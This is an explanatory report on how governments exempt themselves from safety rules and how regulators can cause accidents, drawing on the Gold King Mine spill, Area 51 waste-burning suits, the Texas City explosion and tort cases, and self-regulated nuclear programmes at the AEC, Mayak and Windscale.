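# Government exemptions from safety rules, and regulators as a source of accidents

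## What is a safety exemption for the state, and how does a regulator become a hazard?

A safety exemption is any rule or practice that frees an actor from a safety duty that binds others doing the same thing, or from enforcement of that duty. Governments give themselves many of these exemptions. Public laboratories, weapons plants and armed forces handle some of the most dangerous materials there are, often under looser rules than a company would face, or under the same rules but with nobody able to enforce them. Agencies set up to protect the public also sometimes cause accidents themselves. The Gold King Mine spill in Colorado in August 2015 raises both problems and is unusually well documented.

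### The Gold King Mine spill

On the morning of 5 August 2015, a crew led by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was digging at the collapsed entrance of the abandoned Gold King Mine, above the town of Silverton. At 10:51 a little clear water came out of the rock face. Within minutes it had turned orange, and over most of the next hour about three million gallons of acidic water containing lead, arsenic, cadmium and other metals ran down Cement Creek into the Animas River. The crew got out of the way and nobody was hurt. Downstream, towns shut their drinking-water intakes and farmers lost their irrigation. The plume reached Lake Powell, in Utah, nine days later.

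The mine was polluting the river long before EPA arrived. The agency's internal watchdog, the EPA Office of Inspector General, reported in *Gold King Mine Release* (2017) that the mine had leaked steadily since 2005 at about 200 gallons a minute or more, which is about three million gallons every ten days. EPA had come to look for a way to reduce or clean that flow. Under Superfund, the federal law on hazardous waste sites, it was carrying out a "removal site evaluation", the fact-finding that comes before any decision to clean up. An EPA official, the on-scene coordinator, directed the work. A contractor dug with an excavator, and geologists from Colorado's mining division advised.

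The crew's central mistake, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Technical Evaluation of the Gold King Mine Incident* (2015), a review by the federal government's dam and water agency, was to think the tunnel behind the blockage was only partly full. Water was seeping out about six feet above the tunnel floor, so the team inferred that the water inside stood at about the same height. But the blockage contained a good deal of clay, which held the water back, so the level outside was a poor guide to the pressure inside. The flow from the mine had also dropped, from 200 gallons a minute in 2009 to 112 in August 2014 and 69 in August 2015 (figures that are hard to reconcile with the Inspector General's steady 200). The team apparently attributed the drop to the season, but it happened because the blockage was letting less and less water through.

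The tunnel's slope increased the water pressure on the blockage. The tunnel rises into the mountain at about one percent, so 1,000 feet in, its floor is ten feet higher than at the entrance. Water only a foot deep there would press on the blockage like a column eleven feet tall, and the tunnel at the entrance was only a little over eight feet high. The on-site coordinator, who had misjudged the tunnel's height, told the Inspector General that he had inadvertently dug to within a foot or two of its top.

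At the nearby Red and Bonita Mine, EPA had drilled down from above and measured the water before opening the entrance. It considered drilling at Gold King but didn't. Reclamation concluded that drilling would have changed the plan and prevented the blowout. The Inspector General was more forgiving, noting that the slope was steep and unstable, no road crossed above the tunnel, drilling might have used up one or two short summer seasons, and no standard required it. These findings don't really conflict, since a competent team had reasons to put off drilling even though it would have worked.

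Nobody disputes that the digging set off the spill, but the investigators disagreed about what the crew was trying to do that day. Reclamation's report described an "urgency to start digging out the plug". The Inspector General found no plan to open the mine on 5 August and noted that experts were due to meet on 14 August to decide whether to go ahead. Majority staff of the House Committee on Natural Resources concluded that EPA had dug into the plug intentionally. The Inspector General relied heavily on statements from people who had been there and had an obvious interest in the answer, and the committee staff were investigating an administration of the other party.

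### Who paid

In December 2016 EPA agreed to pay state, local and tribal governments $4.5 million for their emergency response and turned down another $20.4 million, as CBS News reported in *EPA says it won't repay claims for spill that caused yellow rivers*. The following month it refused the claims of farmers, rafting companies, homeowners and others. CBS News counted 73 claims worth more than $1.2 billion, and EPA later counted 79.

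The ground for refusal was sovereign immunity (Crown immunity in Britain), the doctrine that a state cannot be sued or penalised without its consent. The United States has consented to many injury claims through the Federal Tort Claims Act, but not to claims over "discretionary" acts, meaning governmental acts that call for judgment. An EPA claims officer, with guidance from the Justice Department, classed the mine investigation as discretionary. EPA's *Decision on Federal Tort Claims Act Claims* (2017) explains that Congress made this exception so that agencies could act without fear of paying damages if something went wrong. This is a serious argument, because an agency that had to pay for damage at every polluted mine it worked on might well leave them alone.

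Seven months later a new EPA administrator, Scott Pruitt, promised to reconsider. "EPA should be held to the same standard as those we regulate," he said. Several settlements followed. Utah dropped its claims in August 2020 in return for a larger role in the cleanup and, according to EPA (2020), a promise to act on the state's application for $3 million in clean-water funds. The Navajo Nation and New Mexico settled in June 2022. Press reports put New Mexico's total at $32 million, but the State of New Mexico's *Settlement Agreement Between New Mexico and the United States* (2022) breaks that down into $18.1 million for response and enforcement costs, $10 million for damage to natural resources, $400,000 in legal costs, and up to $3.5 million in grants for which the state still had to apply. Colorado got $5 million in 2023, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *State of Colorado approves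 settlement with the federal government*, in a settlement that covered the whole surrounding mining district as well as the blowout.

Private individuals did less well, at least formally. About 300 members of the Navajo Nation received $7.5 million under EPA's *Settlement Agreement Between the Allen Plaintiffs and the United States* (2023), and nine other individuals received $200,000 under EPA's *Settlement Agreement Between the McDaniel Plaintiffs and the United States* (2023). Both sums were formally attorneys' fees connected with the government's loss of evidence, not damages for the spill, and both groups gave up their injury claims. The government admitted no liability in either agreement or in New Mexico's.

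The private owners of a neighbouring mine, Sunnyside Gold and its parent Kinross, also settled with New Mexico, paying $11 million in 2021, a year before the federal government settled, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Gov. Lujan Grisham, Attorney General Balderas, Environment Secretary Kenney* (2022).

### Five roles

Any hazardous activity involves five jobs. A rule-maker writes the safety requirements. An inspector checks that people follow them, and can punish or stop those who don't. A funder pays for the work. An operator runs it, whether it is a dig, a reactor or a laboratory. A user wants the result, such as electricity, a vaccine or information.

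At Gold King, EPA was involved in all five. It published nonbinding handbooks on abandoned mines, and it enforces federal pollution law. It paid the contractors, and its coordinator told the excavator operator when to dig and when to stop. It was also the user, because it wanted to observe from inside Gold King how the water responded when it sealed the Red and Bonita Mine next door.

To drill, EPA would have had to spend money and at least one season's work, and it would have lost its chance to see the inside of Gold King before the sealing. EPA also decided whether the risk was large enough to justify drilling. It did ask for advice, and Colorado's geologists told the Inspector General they had been comfortable with its estimates. But Colorado's mining division had itself closed the entrance in 2009, in a way that Reclamation later judged inadequately designed, so it was hardly an independent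 reviewer. Consulting Colorado was also not the same as needing its permission. Reclamation found few written requirements that bind any government agency reopening an abandoned mine, and recommended that independent experts review such plans in future wherever a failure could do serious harm.

The overlap recurred after the accident, when EPA arranged and funded the outside review. The Reclamation engineer who led it had advised EPA on the Red and Bonita Mine that May, and was due at Gold King on 14 August to advise on the work that the review later examined. The Inspector General accepted that this looked bad but found that the review had been independent in practice, and its findings were critical. However, the review did not explain what had happened inside EPA in the days before the spill, and a peer reviewer from the Army Corps of Engineers objected to the omission. The review team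 answered that it had been hired to find technical causes, not to ask why people made their decisions.

Self-regulation means that the agency running a hazardous activity also sets or enforces its safety rules. External regulation is oversight by a body that does not run, fund or promote the activity. Many outsiders examined Gold King before and after the accident, but they did so as advisers or invited reviewers, which is a weaker form of oversight than external regulation.

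Self-regulation is not always foolish, since the people who do dangerous work usually understand it better than anyone else. EPA's two coordinators had more than fifty years of experience between them, but that was no substitute for someone with no stake in the schedule who could require them to measure the water first.

### Three complaints that are easily confused

Much of the anger about Gold King ran together complaints that call for different remedies.

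The plainest exemption for a state activity is a scope exclusion, a clause that places an activity, such as military use, wholly outside a law. The Gold King case involved a similar gap. Federal safety rules require a mining company to find out where the water is and how much there is, preferably by drilling, before it digs near flooded old workings. The Bureau of Reclamation found no equivalent requirement for reopening an abandoned mine. The gap is not an exemption for government, because the rule depends on whether the mine is operating or abandoned, not on who is digging. Public agencies benefit from it in practice because they run the abandoned-mine programmes, though it may be an oversight.

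An activity may also be covered by rules that no one enforces. In October 2016 the Inspector General announced evidence that an EPA employee may have violated the Clean Water Act, the main federal water-pollution law, and made false statements. Federal prosecutors declined the case, and it went to senior EPA managers instead, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. declines prosecution of government worker in Gold King Mine spill* (2016). One declined case is little evidence of special treatment, since prosecutors also drop weak cases against private citizens. The absence of a fine is stronger evidence. "The government doesn't fine itself," Thomas Sansonetti, a former head of the Justice Department's environment division, told The Washington Times (2015). EPA kept its powers over other people, including Todd Hennis, who owned a mining claim below the mine. The agency built a treatment plant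 on his land, and his lawyers' organisation says it threatened him with fines of more than $59,000 a day if he refused access, as the Denver Gazette reported in *EPA settles with landowner over Gold King Mine disaster* (2024). He settled with EPA for an undisclosed sum.

The remaining complaint is that a safety body's own protective work can cause harm, even without an exemption. EPA was at the mine to reduce pollution, and its digging released more. The same thing can happen in a high-containment laboratory, which is built for dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two strictest of the four levels. A technician there could catch a disease while testing a vaccine meant to prevent it, even if the laboratory followed every rule in force.

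A legislature can close a gap in the rules, but someone outside the agency needs the power to enforce them if they go unenforced. Neither reform is enough when protective work is itself the hazard, because a fully regulated agency can still dig into a flooded mine. Someone also has to ask whether the work is worth its risk and whether there is a safer way to do it.

### Does exemption cause accidents?

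Gold King is weak evidence that exempt governments are careless. Nothing in the investigations suggests that the crew dug less carefully because EPA could not be fined or easily sued. The excavator operator said they took off a little material, stopped, looked, and took off a little more, about a dozen times over two or three hours. Immunity did much to determine who bore the losses afterwards, but it is much harder to show that it had any part in causing them.

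The missing rule is a better candidate, because the mining companies' duty would have required EPA to establish the extent of the water before digging. EPA might still have avoided drilling, since the duty can also be met with old mine maps or geophysical surveys. But Reclamation used mine maps to calculate that the water had probably reached the top of the tunnel as early as 2009, so the cheaper method might have been enough.

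The mine might have burst anyway. *EPA Employees Responsible for Colo. Mine Disaster Will Not Face Criminal Charges* (Route Fifty, 2016) reports that EPA's internal review called a blowout "likely inevitable". That finding is convenient for EPA, but Reclamation also thought the plug might eventually have failed on its own. Reclamation notes, too, that strict requirements have reduced blowouts at operating mines without ending them. Private industry has also had far worse disasters. In 1972 a Pittston Coal Company dam failed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 125 people and releasing an estimated 132 million gallons of coal waste, forty-four times the Gold King volume.

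The question for the rest of this report is whether exemption causes accidents, or whether states run the most dangerous activities and would have accidents under any rules. EPA was at Gold King because the mine was dangerous and nobody else was fixing it. Governments also handle plutonium, smallpox and warheads, so a simple count of public accidents would look bad even if exemption had no effect. A fair test compares similar work in public and private hands, or the same facility before and after it comes under an outside regulator. Even that comparison can mislead, because an operator with no duty to report its accidents will seem safer than it is.

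## How does the law exempt the state, and on what grounds?

EPA escaped most of the legal consequences of Gold King because a rule was missing, regulators rarely fine government agencies, and the agency was immune from damages. State exemptions from safety rules come from several parts of the law, not a single statute. A legislature can leave a state activity out of a law or let an agency regulate itself. It can also apply the law but withhold the fines, or let the head of government waive the law case by case. The law can bar injured people from recovering damages, and the state can keep the evidence secret. The United States offers the fullest examples because it puts many of its exemptions in writing and injured people have challenged them in court for more than seventy years.

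### Laws that leave the state out

For more than thirty years the Royal Navy ran a small training reactor called Jason at its college in Greenwich, London. When Britain dismantled it in the late 1990s, the European Commission asked for details of the plan for the radioactive waste. The Euratom treaty on nuclear energy requires member states to provide such details, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that Britain did not have to in this case, because the treaty did not cover military uses of nuclear energy. This was a scope exclusion, though the judges inferred it from the treaty's silence. It depended on the reactor's purpose rather than on how radioactive the waste was.

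Some exclusions are narrower. The European Union's 1989 directive on workplace safety exempts armed forces and police only where the special nature of their work unavoidably conflicts with it, and even then governments must protect their staff as far as possible. The exemption covers soldiers under fire but would be hard to apply to an army payroll office.

A legislature can also put an agency in charge of its own safety. In July 1926 lightning set off explosions at a navy ammunition depot at Lake Denmark, New Jersey, killing about twenty people. In response, Congress created a board of officers to oversee how the armed services stored explosives. Its successor, the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board, still reviews the department's depots and helps write its explosives standards. The choice was reasonable because few people outside the military knew much about storing naval shells,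 but the board answers to the department whose depots it reviews. Congress gave the nuclear weapons programme much broader power over its own safety.

US workplace-safety law exempts government employers from the duties it places on private ones, and gives federal agencies weaker duties instead. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires private employers to meet safety standards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect and fine them. The Act's definition of "employer" excludes federal, state and local governments. A separate section requires the head of each federal agency to run a safety programme consistent with the private standards. An executive order that President Carter signed in 1980 goes further by requiring agencies to comply with OSHA's standards and providing for OSHA inspections, but it excludes military personnel and "uniquely military"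 equipment and operations.

An OSHA inspector who finds an unguarded saw in a private factory can fine the owner and order them to fix it. If the same saw is in a federal workshop, the inspector issues a notice and a deadline. OSHA can take a dispute to more senior officials, but it can't fine the agency. Congress could change this, as it did for the Postal Service in 1998 by making it subject to the Act's penalties, like a private delivery company.

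### Groom Lake

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA), the main federal law on hazardous waste, by contrast requires federal facilities to obey it to the same extent as anyone else. The president can exempt a particular facility if this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts one year but can be renewed, and the president must report to Congress each January on the exemptions granted. A lack of money is not a sufficient reason unless the president asked Congress for the money and Congress refused.

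Carter used the power broadly in October 1980, when he exempted Fort Allen, an army base in Puerto Rico, from RCRA and other environmental laws so that it could house refugees. The best-known use is much narrower and concerns Area 51, the Air Force base beside Groom Lake in Nevada.

Former workers alleged that the base burned toxic waste in the open during the 1980s. Their lawyer, Jonathan Turley, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Lawsuits Allege Environmental Crimes at Secret Air Base* that contractors and the military filled trenches with 55-gallon drums of paints, solvents and other chemicals, poured jet fuel over them and lit them with a flare or torch. A former guard said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Documents may help former Area 51 officer land settlement* that 30 to 50 drums of waste from stealth-aircraft coatings arrived each week and that there was a burn every Wednesday.

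Two sheet-metal workers from Area 51, Robert Frost and Walter Kasza, died before their cases reached judgment. The Seattle Times' *Widows' Demand* (1997) reports that Frost died at 57 of a liver disease that doctors associated with smoke containing dioxin, and Kasza at 73 of kidney cancer. Frost had claimed about $300 in lost wages, but his claim failed after a company superintendent testified that no burning took place at the base. The workers and widows who later sued wanted an apology and the names of the chemicals the workers had breathed, so that doctors could treat the survivors. They did not ask for compensation. Workers faced ten years in prison for talking about their jobs, and Frost's widow said they could not even tell his doctor where he worked.

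They brought two suits in 1994, one accusing the Air Force of breaking RCRA and the other accusing EPA of failing to inspect the base and publish the results, as RCRA required. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeals in both suits in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998).

After the suit against EPA began, EPA staff inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995 and made their report available to Nevada officials with the right security clearances. The trial judge, Philip Pro, then ruled that RCRA contained no exception for classified reports, so EPA had to publish the report unless the president granted an exemption. President Clinton signed one on 29 September 1995. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 95-45* (1995) exempted the base only from provisions that would require it to disclose classified information. Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United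 States*, told Congress that disclosure would harm national security. President George W. Bush was still renewing the exemption in 2003, as the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2003–39* (2003) shows.

Formally, the Air Force never received permission to burn anything. The suit against it failed because of the state secrets privilege, a rule of evidence that lets the head of a department withhold military secrets from a court. The Air Force would not confirm whether the base used jet fuel or car batteries. Its secretary, Sheila Widnall, argued that foreign intelligence services routinely analyse air, water and soil to work out what a base is doing. Turley replied that most of the chemicals were common to any aircraft plant, and that the court could remove anything sensitive from the public record. The Ninth Circuit read the classified declarations and held that the subject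 of the suit was itself a state secret, so there could be no trial. In November 1998, the Supreme Court declined to hear the workers' appeal, according to RCFP's *High court won’t review “state secrets” privilege in ‘Area 51’ case* (1998).

One of the appeal judges, Tashima, agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had undermined the statute. Congress had made the president alone accountable for RCRA exemptions, which must be renewed yearly and reported to Congress. A department head can claim the privilege, which never expires and requires no report. Tashima's objection is persuasive, because an official who can choose between the two has little reason to ask for an exemption. The Air Force did not seek one until Pro's ruling forced it to.

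Other parts of the government had trouble acting as a check. The same team of Justice Department lawyers defended both the Air Force and the EPA, which was supposed to be inspecting the Air Force. The department also opened a criminal investigation, and in 1996 Pro let its agents interview the workers, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Area 51 interviews allowed* (1996). The department later told the appeals court that it had closed the investigation. No court ever decided whether the burning was illegal or whether the smoke killed anyone.

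Presidents also waive rules for activities that are not secret. Trump (2026), in *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force’s Jet Fighter Training Operations*, exempted fighter training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from almost all federal, state and local water-pollution requirements for a year from 20 April 2026. He left in place the standards for new pollution sources and toxic discharges, which the Clean Water Act does not allow a president to waive. The White House justified the exemption in *President Donald J. Trump Issues Presidential Determination to Support U.S. Air Force* (2026) by saying that the training is vital to combat readiness and that "Excessive regulation threatens operational effectiveness." The document gives no example of training that the water rules had stopped. Trump's exemption, like Clinton's, named a pending lawsuit over the activity it covered.

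Without a waiver, the Air Force needs a permit like anyone else. It has run a site on Guam for burning and detonating old munitions since 1982, according to JD Supra, and has renewed its RCRA permit there for decades. A local environmental group challenged the latest renewal, and the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2025 that the government must first study the environmental effects. Bloomberg Law's *Justices to Hear Air Force Challenge in Guam Munitions Case* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had agreed to review that ruling. An outside regulator can therefore license open burning by the military, and a court can review it, at least where the base is not secret.

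### When people can sue for damages

Before 1946, a person injured by a federal employee's carelessness usually had to ask Congress to pass a private bill to seek compensation. Members introduced about 2,000 of these bills in a typical Congress. The Federal Tort Claims Act replaced most of them with a right to sue the United States for negligence wherever a private person would be liable.

The Act's exception for discretionary functions, which EPA relied on after Gold King, removes part of this right. It applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". The government has to show that its employee was making the kind of choice that Congress meant to protect, but not that the employee was careful. Courts have long disagreed about which choices those are.

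The argument began with Texas City, where the French ship *Grandcamp* caught fire at the dock on the morning of 16 April 1947 while carrying ammonium nitrate fertiliser. It exploded within about an hour, and a second ship blew up that night. More than 560 people died and some 3,000 were injured. The US Army had organised the fertiliser's production in former munitions plants for a programme to feed occupied Germany, Japan and Korea, but by the time of the fire the cargo was in private and French hands.

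The trial judge found the government negligent at almost every stage. Its plants had coated the fertiliser grains with wax, rosin and petroleum jelly, which made them easier to ignite, packed them hot in paper bags, and put no warning of the danger on the labels. Three months before the disaster, after a fire in a railway car, the railways' explosives bureau suggested packing the fertiliser at a lower temperature. Officers at two of the plants advised against this because the available ways of cooling it would greatly raise costs or cut production.

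In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court found that this exchange helped the government because it showed that officials had used their judgment, which the Act protected. By four votes to three, the court held that officials had made the disputed decisions at a "planning" rather than an "operational" level. It also held that the protection covered subordinates who carried out the plan, since victims could otherwise get around it by suing over the subordinates' work.

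Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that, on the majority's reading, the old doctrine that the king can do no wrong had merely become "The King can do only little wrongs." He thought that choosing a paper bag was no more an act of government than the same choice in a private factory. A private company that had always put expediency before safety when the two conflicted would have had to pay damages, and he considered the threat of damages one of the law's best ways of making people careful with dangerous things.

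The victims went back to Congress, which the Act had been meant to prevent. HeinOnline's *The Explosion That Destroyed Texas City* (2025) notes that a Senate committee held hearings on a bill to settle their claims. Congress passed a relief act in 1955 that eventually paid about $17 million of the $200 million the claimants had sought.

In 1955 the court narrowed the exception, holding that it protects the decision to run a lighthouse but not a failure to keep the lighthouse in working order. In 1984 it protected the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to spot-check new aircraft designs instead of examining everything, because the agency had to decide how to use a limited number of inspectors. The exception makes most sense in a case like this, because a judge who awarded damages for the missed inspection would in effect be telling Congress how many inspectors to hire.

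The test courts use today comes from a vaccine case. In May 1979 a two-month-old boy, Kevan Berkovitz, was given oral polio vaccine and caught polio from it. The disease left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the safety data the regulations required, and that another had released a batch it knew to be substandard. The Justice Department argued in its *Brief for the United States* that the exception barred claims of negligence in running a safety programme.

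The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A court must first ask whether the employee had a choice. If a statute, regulation or firm agency policy prescribed exactly what to do, there was no discretion to protect and the suit can go ahead. If the employee did have a choice, the government is immune only if it was the kind of choice that rests on public policy, such as a trade-off between safety and cost. The Supreme Court had to assume that the family's allegations were true, so it ruled that they could sue without finding that the agencies had done anything wrong.

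In a 1991 banking case, *United States v. Gaubert*, the court dropped the distinction between planning and operations that had decided *Dalehite*. Day-to-day decisions can now also be immune if policy considerations could have guided them, whether or not the official thought about policy.

These rules give agencies an awkward incentive to leave safety decisions to their staff's judgment. An agency can be sued for breaking a precise safety procedure it has bound itself to, but usually not for how its staff use their discretion. The lack of a drilling rule at Gold King made it much easier for EPA to class the digging as discretionary.

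The exception has mattered most to people harmed by the nuclear weapons programme. The United States tested atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada in the 1950s and early 1960s, and fallout drifted over towns downwind. Nearly 1,200 people sued the government over some 500 deaths and injuries. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as a sample and, in *Allen v. United States* (1984), held the government liable on nine. He rejected fourteen and left one undecided (*Allen v. United States*, 10th Cir. 1987).

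The appeals court overturned even this mixed result, holding that decisions about how to run the tests, including how to monitor fallout and warn people, were discretionary, and the Supreme Court refused to review the case, according to LSU's *Atomic Fallout Cases*. In *Begay v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit had already applied the same exception to bar uranium miners' claims that federal agencies had failed to set safety standards for the mines or warn miners of known dangers. Both rulings came before *Berkovitz*, but the miners' case would probably have failed that test too, because they complained that the agencies had set no standards.

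### Soldiers, and payment without blame

Soldiers face a broader bar on suing, which applies even when nobody was exercising discretion. In *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court held that soldiers cannot sue the United States for injuries that arise from their service. The decision covered three cases. One soldier had died in a barracks fire, and two had been treated by allegedly negligent army surgeons, one of whom had left a towel inside his patient. The court later explained in *Dalehite* that the armed forces already had a uniform compensation system, which Congress had not meant to replace with lawsuits under the laws of different states.

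The rule makes sense for orders given in battle, which few people want a jury to review, but it also covers routine surgery. Since 2019 Congress has let service members claim compensation for malpractice from the Defense Department, but the department decides the claims itself, and service members still cannot take them to court. Compensation can support an injured soldier or a bereaved family, but a pension office has no reason to investigate the cause of a barracks fire.

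Congress eventually compensated the victims of nuclear testing in a similar way. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 apologised to them and offered fixed payments to people who developed certain diseases. People who had lived downwind could receive $50,000, test participants $75,000, and uranium miners $100,000. Downwinders had to show where and when they had lived there, and what illness they had. They did not have to prove negligence, or that fallout had caused their cancer, which is almost impossible to show for one person.

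By the time the programme lapsed in June 2024, it had paid about $2.6 billion on more than 41,000 claims. Congress revived it in July 2025 through that year's tax and spending law. Downwinders can now receive $100,000, and the law covers many people the original excluded, including New Mexicans who lived downwind of the first atomic test in 1945 and people exposed to weapons waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claims are due by the end of 2027.

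The compensation payments have served the victims far better than the courts did. They have little value as a safety measure, because the first ones came nearly three decades after open-air testing ended, and the money came from taxpayers rather than from any agency that still had tests to run.

### Do the official reasons hold up?

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for exempting a state programme, and Widnall's point about soil samples shows that it is sometimes a legitimate one. But Groom Lake is also the best evidence against keeping inspectors out. Once somebody sued, EPA found staff who could enter one of the most secret bases in the country and finish an inspection in about three months. Secrecy therefore justifies requiring security clearances for inspectors and withholding their reports from the public, but it does not justify going without inspection. When inspections are secret,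 though, outsiders cannot tell whether they are any good, and a sick worker's doctor still learns nothing. The Federation of American Scientists later published an Air Force safety manual for crews responding to accidents involving the F-117A stealth fighter, and press reports said that its warnings had never reached the Area 51 workers. The manual dates from 2005, a decade after the lawsuits, so it does not prove that the Air Force could have released the same information earlier, but it suggests that some safety warnings can be given without revealing military secrets.

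Scarce expertise is a good reason to choose a specialist inspector, as Congress did for explosives after Lake Denmark, but it isn't a reason for the specialist to work for the operator. The government had plenty of expertise before Texas City. According to the dissent in *Dalehite*, one wartime agency hired a laboratory to test the fertiliser for fire and explosion, then ended the tests halfway through, against the laboratory's recommendation. Someone outside the programme might have had the authority to insist on finishing them.

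A more constitutional argument is that voters elect the president to run the executive branch. The Justice Department has long maintained that one executive agency should not sue another, because both answer to the president, who ought to settle their disagreements. This is a reasonable objection to EPA suing the Air Force, but a much weaker one to EPA inspecting it, because the president can still overrule the result. Under the RCRA waiver, the president already has the last word and must put the decision in writing. The argument also doesn't apply to state inspectors, who don't work for the president, although they need Congress's permission to enforce their rules against a federal facility.

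Another objection is that a government fining itself only moves public money between its own accounts. That is true of the Treasury as a whole, but an agency head whose budget shrinks by a million dollars will notice. Whether a fine improves safety is harder to say, since the agency may take the money from repairs. Damages under the Tort Claims Act are a weaker incentive than fines, because a general government fund pays nearly all of them and the agency that caused the harm often loses nothing. This equally weakens Jackson's argument that liability encourages care and the official fear that it would make agencies too timid to act. The objection about moving public money applies only to financial penalties, and an inspector who can't impose a fine can still have the power to stop the work.

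Only urgency can justify having no inspector at all, and only while the emergency lasts. An army under attack, for example, cannot wait for a permit. Most of the exemptions described above covered less urgent activities. Groom Lake's exemption lasted for years, and the Air Force's training flights, the subject of a lawsuit filed in 2023, were routine. The fertiliser programme had a better claim to urgency because people in the occupied countries were short of food, but the government had been making the product since 1943 and had time to finish testing it.

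## What happened when nuclear agencies regulated themselves?

The American project to build the atomic bomb had a strong claim to urgency, because its scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. No outside inspector oversaw its safety. At the start of 1947 a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the project's plants and laboratories. The wartime emergency had ended, but the commission kept making its own safety rules. It produced plutonium, built and tested weapons, and decided how much radiation its workers and neighbours could safely receive.

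### One commission, two jobs

At first only the government could own a reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run them under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and required the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. Giving the AEC both jobs made some sense, because nearly everyone who understood reactors already worked for it or its contractors, and there was no industry yet to regulate.

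The two jobs came into conflict within two years. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns, about thirty miles from Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers reported that nobody knew enough to be confident of running it safely at that site. The commission withheld the report from the public and issued a construction permit that August. Labour unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit, partly because the AEC would have to consider safety again before the reactor could run. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Almost no radioactivity escaped and nobody was hurt. The accident gave the advisers' doubts some support, although the metal came from a liner that the builders had added late in construction as a safety measure.

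By the early 1970s the argument had moved to the emergency cooling systems of ordinary power stations. The AEC held long public hearings on them in 1972 and 1973. Scientists from its own laboratories testified that the systems might not work as the commission assumed, and some said their superiors had discouraged them from raising these doubts. Congress abolished the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began licensing civilian reactors in January 1975, while research, promotion and weapons went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

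The weapons plants remained outside the NRC's authority because of definitions Congress had written twenty years earlier. The 1954 act requires any "person" who runs a reactor to have a licence, but its definition of a person excludes the AEC, much as workplace-safety law excludes the government from its definition of an employer. Another clause exempts contractors who build or run facilities "under contract with and for the account of" the commission. The AEC's successors inherited both exemptions. The public dispute had been about power stations, the weapons work was secret, and some of the plants were so old that they might have failed an ordinary licensing review. Congress did make an exception that became important fifty years later, giving the NRC the job of licensing new demonstration reactors meant to show that a design was fit for commercial use.

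The AEC was stricter with companies than with itself. It generally expected the owners of large power stations to put a strong, sealed containment building around the reactor, but its own plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and Savannah River, in South Carolina, had none. The age of the AEC's reactors explains some of the difference. However, the AEC finished the N Reactor at Hanford without a containment building in 1963, when it was already asking companies for one.

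### Mayak and Windscale

The Mayak plant in the southern Urals made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Its most radioactive liquid waste went into steel tanks in an underground concrete vault. The waste generated its own heat, so the tanks were cooled with water. The cooling failed in one tank, and the instruments that should have given warning did not work. The liquid boiled away and left a dry crust of nitrate and acetate salts, a potentially explosive mixture. On 29 September 1957 the tank blew up with the force of tens of tons of TNT and threw off a 160-ton concrete lid.

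The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity (a curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium). Most of it fell close to the tank. About a tenth drifted north-east in a plume some 300 kilometres long, over land where about 270,000 people lived. Soviet authorities moved about 11,000 of them. The first thousand or so left within ten days, but most of the others waited eight months or longer and ate contaminated food in the meantime. There is no reliable count of the deaths.

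The same ministry ran Mayak, set its production targets and supervised its safety. It was called the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a deliberately dull name. After the accident, a local newspaper explained the glow in the sky as northern lights. The CIA knew within a few years that there had been an accident but said nothing in public, possibly because American plants stored similar waste. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the Soviet government admitted it in 1989.

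Any competent inspector who could enter the vault or read its maintenance records would have found a tank of self-heating waste with no working cooling or gauges. But the inspector would also have needed the power to stop plutonium production, which nobody outside the Soviet leadership had in 1957. From 1949 to 1956, Mayak had poured liquid waste into the Techa River, from which villagers drank, as a matter of policy. External regulation would probably have prevented the explosion, but it is hard to imagine the Soviet state of the time allowing it.

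Britain is a better test of self-regulation, because it had courts, newspapers and a long tradition of factory inspection. Its two plutonium reactors at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, were huge stacks of graphite with uranium in horizontal channels, and fans blew air through them for cooling. Neutrons knock the carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later come out suddenly as heat. To prevent this, the operators warmed the core from time to time to release the energy under control, and this safety procedure started the fire.

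On 8 October 1957, during the ninth such warming of the first reactor, the operators thought the core was cooling too soon and heated it again. Their thermometers were not in the hottest parts. Fuel caught fire, but nobody realised until 10 October. The next day, the staff put out the fire by using water, which they feared might cause an explosion, and shutting off the air.

The smoke carried radioactive iodine, caesium and polonium across England and into continental Europe. The authorities poured away the milk from about 200 square miles of farmland, which spared many children a radiation dose to the thyroid. Estimates of the eventual deaths, based on models rather than counted cases, range from about 30 to about 100. The contamination would have been worse without the filters at the top of the chimneys. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them after construction had begun, and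 the staff called them Cockcroft's Folly. Self-regulation works best when it has insiders like him, with enough standing to insist on unpopular precautions.

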